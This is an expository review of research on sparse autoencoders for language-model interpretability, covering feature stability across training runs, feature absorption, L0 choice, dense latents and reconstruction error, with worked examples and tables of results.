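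The test is hard in that it has 20 active features per 100 dimensions, whereas the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model use about seven latents per 100 dimensions. But it is also easy because the features occur independently of one another. TopK is also not reliably the best design. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated data in 768 dimensions with about 60 active features, all equally common. With 3,072 features, the directions that TopK learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 features, this fell to 0.18, little better than random directions would score. Korznikov and colleagues found near-perfect recovery with twice as many features per dimension as in the 12,288-feature case. The two studies differ in several ways, and it isn't clear which differences matter.

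### Nearly random dictionaries on a real model

No one has a list of a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE can score well without learning its directions freely. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, along with three restricted versions of these SAEs. One froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another froze the encoder's. The third, which they call soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

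The researchers measured interpretability with an auto-interpretability score, the share of passages for which a latent's description led to the right prediction. The probing score measures how well a classifier detects a concept, such as sentiment, from one latent; guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, they move latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

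The best restricted version came close to the fully trained SAE on all three. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the best version wasn't always the same one, as the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
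| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The random decoder nearly matched the trained SAE at probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen version did the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. They were better at reconstruction in every comparison.

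"Soft-frozen" latents can learn more than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point consists of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can change. If that perpendicular direction matches a real feature, the latent has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match could be enough for a good score. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

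The fully random decoder is therefore a cleaner control for learned directions. Its probing score is the most damaging result in the study. Among 73,728 latents that a trained encoder computes from the activations, some will track sentiment or topic even if their decoder directions are meaningless. The editing scores are harder to interpret because the test barely distinguished between trained and restricted SAEs at a later layer of Gemma, where all of them scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

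Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs and are not judging SAEs themselves. They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new SAE design and comparing the scores.

### What a second training run finds

Researchers can test a real model's dictionary without knowing the true features by training the same SAE again from different random weights and comparing the two dictionaries. If they disagree, at least one of them isn't the true dictionary.

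Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a small Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

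Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but the latent it was matched with in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

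Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the larger run, but 2% of its latents strictly matched that run's. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off will therefore stop long before the latents settle.

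Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if its decoder direction alone matched, which is a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

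Removing stable latents did much more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in how often they were active. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and were more likely to detect fragments of words.

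They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good automatic descriptions. Agreement between runs therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, but auto-interpretability scores don't.

But higher agreement between runs doesn't always mean a better SAE. At an L0 of about 60, an SAE with the original ReLU rule had 81% stable latents and explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE explained 89% but had only 52% stable latents. The ReLU runs may agree more because the penalty steers them all towards the same simpler description.

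### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Two runs can find different directions in the same plane, as in the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that in real SAEs, too, the directions vary from run to run but the subspace that contains them stays much the same.

They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly, though the SAEs tended to find the plane itself.

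The evidence on GPT-2 is less direct. The decoder directions of the unstable latents from one run closely approximate the subspace of those from another, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on a different run. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal, so the classifier is the better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every unstable latent.

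Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how close each latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions. In SAEs on a small Pythia model, crowded latents were instead more stable than isolated ones.

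The matches for crowded latents were real, and didn't arise just because a crowded latent has more chances of landing near some unrelated direction in the other SAE. Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents were active, and found a median correlation of 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best. Having many close neighbours evidently doesn't make a latent interchangeable with them.

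### Methods that agree more often

If part of the disagreement comes from the method, a better method should reduce it. An ordinary SAE estimates the code for an activation in a single pass through its encoder. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a small optimisation problem that they solve for each activation before updating the dictionary. They also added a penalty for latents that point in similar directions when they are active together.

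This method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, recovered the dictionary and the coefficients almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings. Ordinary SAEs failed in some of these settings, even though the true dictionary must have been recoverable. On real vision and language models, agreement between its runs was 17.6% higher for dictionaries and 35.9% higher for coefficients than the average for six SAE designs.

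Choi and colleagues had earlier kept a trained SAE's dictionary and recalculated only the codes. This raised the codes' correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98 for a ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents, but barely changed it for one with 12,288 latents, whose dictionary was poor. The encoder is therefore a weak point even when the dictionary is good, as Nelson and colleagues also argue. Their redesigned SAE has a more flexible encoder, allows negative coefficients, and encourages the learned directions to meet the isometry condition. It, too, was more consistent across runs than a standard TopK SAE.

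In the artificial data, methods that gave consistent results when repeated also tended to be right. The correlation between consistency and true recovery was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. This is encouraging, but all of these data sets were built from a sparse dictionary. A method can also be consistent because it always makes the same mistake. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) describes data with perpendicular directions in order of variance and returns the same directions every time, but this is not evidence that a model's features are perpendicular.

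### Atomic features

PCA is less consistent when the data change, and Peng and colleagues use this in the best case so far that sparse features are real. Their argument starts with a theorem about when a sparse dictionary has no serious rivals. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, which they call atoms, with no negative coefficients. They also require that

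||Av|| ≥ γ||v||

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A is the dictionary and γ a fixed positive number. This is the lower half of the isometry condition. Finally, the inputs must be rich, which means that every group of K atoms occurs together somewhere, at strengths that vary freely.

Any dictionary that meets the same overlap condition and reproduces every activation exactly needs at least K active entries. If it has the same M and K as the atomic dictionary, it must be that dictionary in a different order. If it has even one entry fewer, some inputs will need at least 2K active entries. Peng and colleagues call such a sparse system "rigid". They have verified their theoretical results in Lean, a language for checking proofs.

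The case of equal size shows how the proof works. When K is 2, the activations of texts that mention a tree and a sidewalk fill out the plane spanned by those two atoms. A finite number of lines can't cover a plane, so the rival must use two of its own directions to span it. The same is true of the plane spanned by the tree and dog atoms. The two planes meet only along the tree direction, so the direction the rival uses in both must be the tree direction.

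The theorem allows more rival dictionaries than "rigid" suggests. Replacing only two atoms, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with (3, −1) and (−1, 3), or with a milder rotation if these overlap too much, gives a dictionary of the same size that still reproduces everything. An input that used only one of the two original atoms now needs one extra entry, so the maximum rises from K to K + 1, which the theorem allows. Nobody knows K for a real model, and an SAE with its L0 set too high would allow many such rivals. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found less agreement between TopK SAEs as k rose. In the smallest Pythia model, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 but only 3% at k = 256, where most latents were hardly ever active.

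The richness assumption is also too strong for language. A text about John Coltrane is also about jazz, so the Coltrane feature never occurs without the jazz feature. Peng and colleagues prove separately that, in their model of such hierarchies, a large enough SAE can recover when each feature is active, but the direction of the narrower feature isn't unique.

### Testing the atomic theory

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom, and they never fit exactly. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. An SAE with m latents and the right K will approximately recover every atom i for which

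pᵢ ≥ C × T(m).

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in which the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms. As SAEs grow, they should therefore recover common atoms first and then rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

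The principle also requires the SAE's error to be within a constant factor of the best possible. The SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test don't meet this requirement in any useful sense. They left 29% of the variance unexplained, although a dictionary of the right size could have reproduced the data almost perfectly. Their failure is compatible with the theorem, but it shows that ordinary training can leave much more error than the theorem assumes.

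Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The first prediction was that many features of a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. This counts against the idea that larger SAEs simply divide everything more finely.

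The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched, depending on the pair of data sets, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for PCA. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because its directions must be perpendicular and depend on the variances of each data set. An SAE trained on a random network would have been a stronger one. The result from GPT-2 with random weights suggests that SAEs would beat that baseline too, but it compares different seeds rather than different texts.

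The theory fits much of the instability between runs. Common latents should be stable and rare ones less so, which is broadly what Gerasimov and colleagues found. Agreement should also fall as dictionaries grow and take in rarer features. Paulo and Belrose found that it does, and took this as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. But the number of shared latents can rise even as the proportion falls. If doubling the dictionary cut the proportion from 60% to 40%, the number would still grow by a third. That would fit the view that larger SAEs find more of the same features, along with more latents that are not yet stable between runs.

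Features that many SAEs share may still not be ones the model computes with, since any regularity in the text could produce them. Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with 131,072 latents across the two embedding models. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, had a counterpart whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, including latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. The two models might have the same atoms or simply reflect the same topics in the text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside a language model next, which would at least let researchers intervene on the shared features and see what changes.

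The third prediction is that a large enough SAE should recover broad and narrow features together. In labelled data on word prefixes, cities and species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered features best at every level. A latent for texts beginning with "a" faded in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller SAEs to match the largest, the latent no longer faded, so their original L0 setting probably caused the fading.

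## What does a sparsity requirement distort or leave out?

An L0 that is too low can make a latent fade and, worse, change the directions that an SAE learns, even if the network's features are sparse and the dictionary has room for all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* using artificial data. They chose the features, so they knew the true L0, which is the average number of features present in each input.

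### Too few active latents

In the researchers' smallest test, five features with orthogonal directions each occurred in 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number present per input, was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with its L0 set to 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started another SAE from the correct directions. Training moved it away from them, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature's direction. This component was negative when the first feature tended to be absent if the others were present, and the latents did not mix features that were uncorrelated.

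Limiting how many latents can be active can favor a latent that matches no single feature. Suppose only one latent may be active at a time, feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both features occur in another 40%, and the rest have neither. The inputs are then the points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A latent along (1, 0), the correct direction for feature 1, reconstructs the first point exactly but misses feature 2 in the second. That gives a squared error of 1 on the second point and an average of 0.4 over all inputs. If the latent tilts to the direction of (0.6, 0.4), the squared errors on the two points are 0.308 and 0.077, and the average falls to 0.154, even though the latent now matches neither feature.

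The same thing happened with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When both were limited to an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents stayed correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. The damage from a low L0 was hard to undo. SAEs that started training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

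For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a side effect of mixing instead. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. The test is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compute, for each one,

c = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents,

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. On the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0.

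On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c rose steeply when L0 was low and was nearly flat over a wide range above that, with the bend at an L0 of about 200. The SAEs near the bend also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks that limit the classifier to a few latents. Many published SAEs, even for large models, have an L0 below 100, so by this test they are too sparse. An L0 of 200 is still under 1% of the 32,768 latents in these SAEs, but about 9% of the number of dimensions in the layer.

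Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the test better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best value. It also works best if the true features point in unrelated directions. If a network stores related features, such as the names of cities, in similar directions, average similarity may not be lowest at the true L0. A single L0 may also not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on another layer of Gemma, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. Finally, a real network has a true L0 only if its activations are sums of separate features, and the test assumes they are.

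### The latent that goes silent on "short"

In the two-feature example, feature 2 never occurred without feature 1, so a second latent along (0, 1) would never be active alone. If it pointed along (1, 1) instead, a single active latent could reconstruct every input exactly. The first latent would then be active only when feature 1 occurred without feature 2, although someone who looked at a few examples would probably label it "feature 1".

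Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It can occur even when L0 is well chosen. In their example, the specific feature for the word "short" always occurs with the general feature "starts with S". Let s be the direction of the general feature and w the direction of the specific one. The activation for "sun" contains s, and the activation for "short" contains s + w. If one latent points along s and a second along w, "short" needs two active latents. If the second points along s + w instead, "short" needs only one, and the reconstruction is just as good. The general latent must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

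If the general feature occurs on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, absorption lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. Partial absorption already helps under the original penalty on total activity. Suppose the specific latent points along w + δs, and the general latent has a strength of 1 − δ on "short". The reconstruction is perfect for any δ between 0 and 1. With s and w at right angles and decoder directions of fixed length, the penalty on "short" is proportional to

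(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. Training can therefore get there by small steps, each of which lowers the loss. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent.

Activations alone can't show whether absorption misrepresents the model or is just another valid description. "Short" never occurs without its S, so activations don't determine whether the direction for "short" should include the one for "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues settled this in one case by intervening on Gemma-2-2B while it named the first letters of words. In one SAE, a latent that detected words starting with S was silent on "short", and a latent for the word "short" was active instead. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. It had no significant effect once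 they removed from that latent the "starts with S" direction, which a linear probe had found across many words. So the model does use the general direction on "short", and the general latent's silence is misleading.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary size or L0 did not eliminate it. Absorption is more harmful than feature splitting, in which a general latent is replaced by several narrower ones. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", but a researcher can easily find both and combine them. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes absorption as a systematic blind spot, and listing the examples that activate a latent most strongly does not reveal it.

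Later theory suggests that better training alone won't eliminate absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that whenever features form a hierarchy, training can get stuck in a solution with absorption. For example, one latent might detect Border Collies while another detects every other breed of dog. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that a general and a specific latent are unstable together in an optimal dictionary unless their directions coincide, and that absorption stabilises them by making them mutually exclusive.

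Changing the objective or the encoder may help more. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual practice of measuring sparsity one input at a time. It reports less of both, with no loss of reconstruction, after adding a term that rewards consistency across inputs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites results on artificial data, where an encoder that picks latents one after another found hierarchies that ordinary SAEs missed.

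### Circles cut into pieces

Absorption distorts features that each have a single direction, but other features need more than one. In the language model Mistral-7B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a ring, as do those for the months. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) report in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving an activation around the ring changes the model's calendar predictions.

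A latent has a single direction. If a feature can take any position on a circle and only one latent may be active for it, each latent covers just the arc around its own direction. Keeping the error below 10% of the circle's radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. If two latents may be active at once, three directions spaced evenly around the circle are enough to rebuild every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature that fills d dimensions, with at most k active directions (k < d), the number of directions needed is at least

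C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where t is the feature's strength, ε the largest error allowed and C a constant. With one active direction, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies this minimum by 10 for a circle and by 100,000 for a six-dimensional feature.

If an SAE has a penalty on total activity, splitting a feature into more latents can still lower the loss, even when more latents are allowed to be active. Consider a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular latents. Using both gives a total activity of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while using a third latent that points straight at it gives only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a latent lowers the average loss. Their proof assumes the feature is equally likely to point anywhere in its subspace, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

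Cutting a ring of months into twelve latents, one for each month, would still give a usable description, but the list of active latents would no longer show that March comes between February and April. That information would be found only in the angles between the latents' directions. In practice, the pieces are also less tidy. An SAE on Mistral-7B had at least 77 latents that responded to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the activity of those 77.

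Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative sorts latents into groups and limits how many groups are active, so that one group can represent a whole ring. On GPT-2, a classifier using one group of six latents was 86% accurate at identifying which member of a family, such as weekdays or colours, a text mentioned, compared with 69% for a classifier using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. Complete absorption of first letters fell from 21% to 9%. The groups were slightly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and they were harder for a language model to describe.

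This design also assumes a particular geometry, in which features fill a flat subspace of up to six dimensions. Similarly, a Matryoshka SAE suits nested features, and a TopK SAE suits inputs that all contain the same number of features. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the group size to two, absorption within families such as weekdays rose from 24% to 43%, close to the 46% of the best ordinary SAE. Some features may not fit any flat subspace. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) mentions earlier work on small recurrent networks that stored sequences in onion-like layers, which a sum of fixed directions can't describe.

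### Reasoning and the word "wait"

A ring needs only two dimensions, but a skill such as reasoning may involve hundreds. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity then favours a simple cue over the skill itself. They model the activation on a passage of reasoning as

h = a·v + b·g.

Here v is the direction of a cue that recurs in such passages, like the word "wait". The random vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, including the wording and the choice of steps. It has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over many dimensions.

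Ma and colleagues assume a perfect dictionary, with one latent for the cue and one for each of the other dimensions. The code minimises the squared error plus λ times the total activity, which shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, well above this cut-off. The strength of g is divided among so many coefficients that most of them fall below it.

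Suppose a and b are equal and λ is a fifth of their value. The cue then keeps 90% of its strength, while g keeps, on average, at most 48% of its squared length if it has 100 dimensions and at most 0.3% if it has 900. A similar theorem holds for TopK. The same loss occurs for any variation that is spread thinly enough, including noise, so the result shows what would happen if reasoning were represented this way, but doesn't show that it is.

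Ma and colleagues picked the 100 latents whose activity differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text, in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination and counting small effects. They examined 248 of the remaining latents using a language model, which wrote passages without reasoning that activated a latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

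Those criteria are strict. The "starts with S" latent would fail a similar test because it misses "short", though it clearly relates to the letter S. The experiments also don't show that sparsity is the cause, because every candidate came from an SAE. Choosing whatever differs most between two kinds of text might favour cue words in any description of the activations, so it would help to run the same test on the network's own neurons or on dense probes. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. Their results are a good reason not to trust a single latent labelled "reasoning", but they are much weaker evidence about whether the network represents reasoning sparsely.

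### Latents that are nearly always active

Many SAEs have dense latents, which are active on 10–50% of tokens. Some researchers have treated these latents as a fault and added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents represent something in the network.

Dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, such as whether a token comes early or late in a sentence. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the highest product. Two exactly opposite latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. If one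 or the other latent in a pair is active on almost every token, the pair adds nearly 1 to L0 to represent a single dense number.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents formed again. Training for longer also didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

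This is good evidence that something in that part of the activations produces dense latents. But the comparison matched only the number of latents, and the dense subspace may well hold more of the variance. An SAE might learn dense latents wherever the variance is high. A fairer control would remove the same share of the variance from elsewhere in the activations. Sun and colleagues also found, somewhat against this explanation, that only one pair of dense latents lined up closely with the direction of greatest variance, while the rest aligned only weakly with even the top five such directions.

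They sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents represent | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | Whichever of a text's main topics is current | Steering brings back a topic from the same text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of them changes how certain the model is |
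| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Part of speech predicts activity fairly well |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The meaning of context-binding latents seems to change from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened either latent in such a pair, the model's continuation often moved towards the topic that latent had marked in that text. For the pairs that worked best, a language model judge could rarely match the continuations to topics from other texts. A single fixed label would be wrong for such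 a latent, no matter how often it is active.

The nullspace latents have the clearest function. They lie along directions that have almost no direct effect on the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for each possible next token. Removing one of these directions still changed the spread of the model's predictions considerably. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation step that rescales activations, so this direction probably adjusts the model's confidence through the rescaling.

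Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Such mixtures are hard to distinguish from single dense features. Among the alphabet latents, for example, one that promotes words starting with "R" was active on 16% of tokens, while a narrower one for "Br" was active on 0.6%. The "R" latent could be one dense feature or a bundle of many sparse ones for particular beginnings of words.

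Counting dense latents could also understate how much of the network is dense. Chanin and colleagues point out that when a dense feature occurs with a sparse one, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by absorbing the dense feature into the sparse latent. A dense feature might then be spread in small amounts across thousands of sparse latents.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's error, x − x̂, contains everything the SAE fails to represent. Larger dictionaries reduce this error, but it appears to level off above zero. Engels and colleagues, who call the unexplained variance "dark matter", studied it in published SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B.

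They first tried to predict the error vector from the activation with a linear function, which accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically for about half. Shrinkage in the reconstructions explains only part of this. If x̂ were always 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, which is linear in x and points in the same direction. Some of the reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations.

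If an SAE has no latent for some feature, and that feature has a direction to itself, a linear function can read the feature off the activation and predict that part of the error. The encoder's own mistakes depend on which latents are active, so a linear function should mostly fail to predict them. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the error has three parts:

error = missing features + dense part of the activation + mistakes the SAE introduces.

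On this view, the linear error contains mostly the first two parts and the non-linear error mostly the third. To check this, they used the output of one SAE as artificial activations, which are sparse sums by construction. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, and noise to the reconstructions to imitate mistakes. Their estimates tracked the amounts added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But when they used random directions instead of an SAE's, the method did not work as expected even without noise, so it depends on real features being arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents.

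Engels and colleagues found that, at an L0 of about 60, larger dictionaries for the middle layers reduced only the linear error. The non-linear error stayed roughly constant, even when they tracked it token by token. This error also seems to contain fewer features that a bigger SAE could learn. A new SAE trained on it had latents that were slightly harder to describe and left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. These differences are small but consistent with the proposed split between linear and non-linear error.

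Leaving the non-linear error out of the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions. Adding either kind of error back improved them roughly in proportion to its size. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate method, while keeping the same dictionary, reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the non-linear part. If the SAE does introduce the non-linear error, a poor choice of latents for a given dictionary and L0 probably isn't the main cause.

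### Dense activations or imperfect training?

The L0 setting may cause the non-linear error. The error fell as L0 rose, and the SAEs in which it stayed constant had an L0 of about 60, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test suggests for a smaller Gemma model. An SAE limited to too few latents has to learn mixed directions, which neither a larger dictionary nor a better choice of latents will fix. Repeating the analysis at an L0 of 200 or more would show how much of the constant part of the error remains. Until then, that part is weak evidence for a dense component in the network.

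The linear error is also ambiguous. It could come from thousands of rare features that the SAE hasn't learned, or from dense noise in directions where activations vary too little for the SAE to use a latent on them. Larger dictionaries should reduce the error from rare features but not the error from dense noise. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated two fitted curves to dictionaries much larger than those of existing SAEs, some linear error remained. That would fit a dense component, but the result depends on the curves holding at those sizes.

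Another of their results limits how large a component of pure noise could be. A linear function of the activation predicted the activation's own squared length almost perfectly. A sum of on-or-off features at right angles would produce this result, because each feature that is present adds a fixed amount to the squared length. No linear function can predict the squared length of noise that is symmetric around zero, because a noise vector and its opposite have the same squared length. The result is less decisive, though, because a few very large activations could dominate the length and make it predictable whatever the rest of the activation is like.

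Dense latents are better evidence than the error that part of the activation is dense, and position is the most convincing case. Every token has a position, and the model always has to track roughly how far it is into a sentence or a text. An SAE could make position look sparse by cutting it into intervals, with one latent for each, but the underlying quantity would still be a single number that is present on every token. The direction that adjusts the model's confidence is also hard to explain as a training fault, since removing it changes what the model does. So at least a small part of the activation is probably dense, but the size of that part is unknown.

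Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to the SAE, a few directions that it can use on every token without a sparsity penalty. If the dense latents disappeared and the remaining latents stayed just as sparse and accurate, the dense latents would have been representing a few dense quantities. If many new dense latents formed instead, either the channel would have been too small or the sparse model would have been wrong for more of the activation. The channel would also capture any sparse features that vary a lot, so researchers would first have to test it on artificial activations with a known dense part.

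## How do dense and sparse descriptions of the same activations compare?

Principal component analysis (PCA) can describe every activation with the same 64 directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with k = 64 also uses 64 numbers, but it picks a different set of directions for each token. The SAE reconstructs activations much more accurately, as it should if they have sparse structure. However, simple dense methods have mostly worked better than SAE latents for detecting or changing what a model represents.

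### The price of choosing directions

Comparing PCA with an SAE at 64 coefficients each is unfair because the SAE description must also specify which latents are active. PCA's 64 directions can be fixed in advance, but the SAE's active latents vary by token, so the choice of latents carries information about the token. With M latents and k active, there are C(M, k) possible sets, so specifying one takes log₂ C(M, k) bits.

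GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. The table shows the cost of 64 coefficients per token, assuming 8 bits for each value.

| Description | Bits to name the directions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| The same 64 directions every time | 0 | 512 |
| Any 64 of 768 orthogonal directions | 314 | 826 |
| Any 64 of 3,072 latents | 444 | 956 |
| Any 64 of 131,072 latents | 792 | 1,304 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues used the formula L0 × log₂D, which would give 741 bits for identifying 64 of 3,072 latents. It counts the bits for each latent's index separately, as if the order mattered. Ignoring the order saves log₂(64!) = 296 bits.

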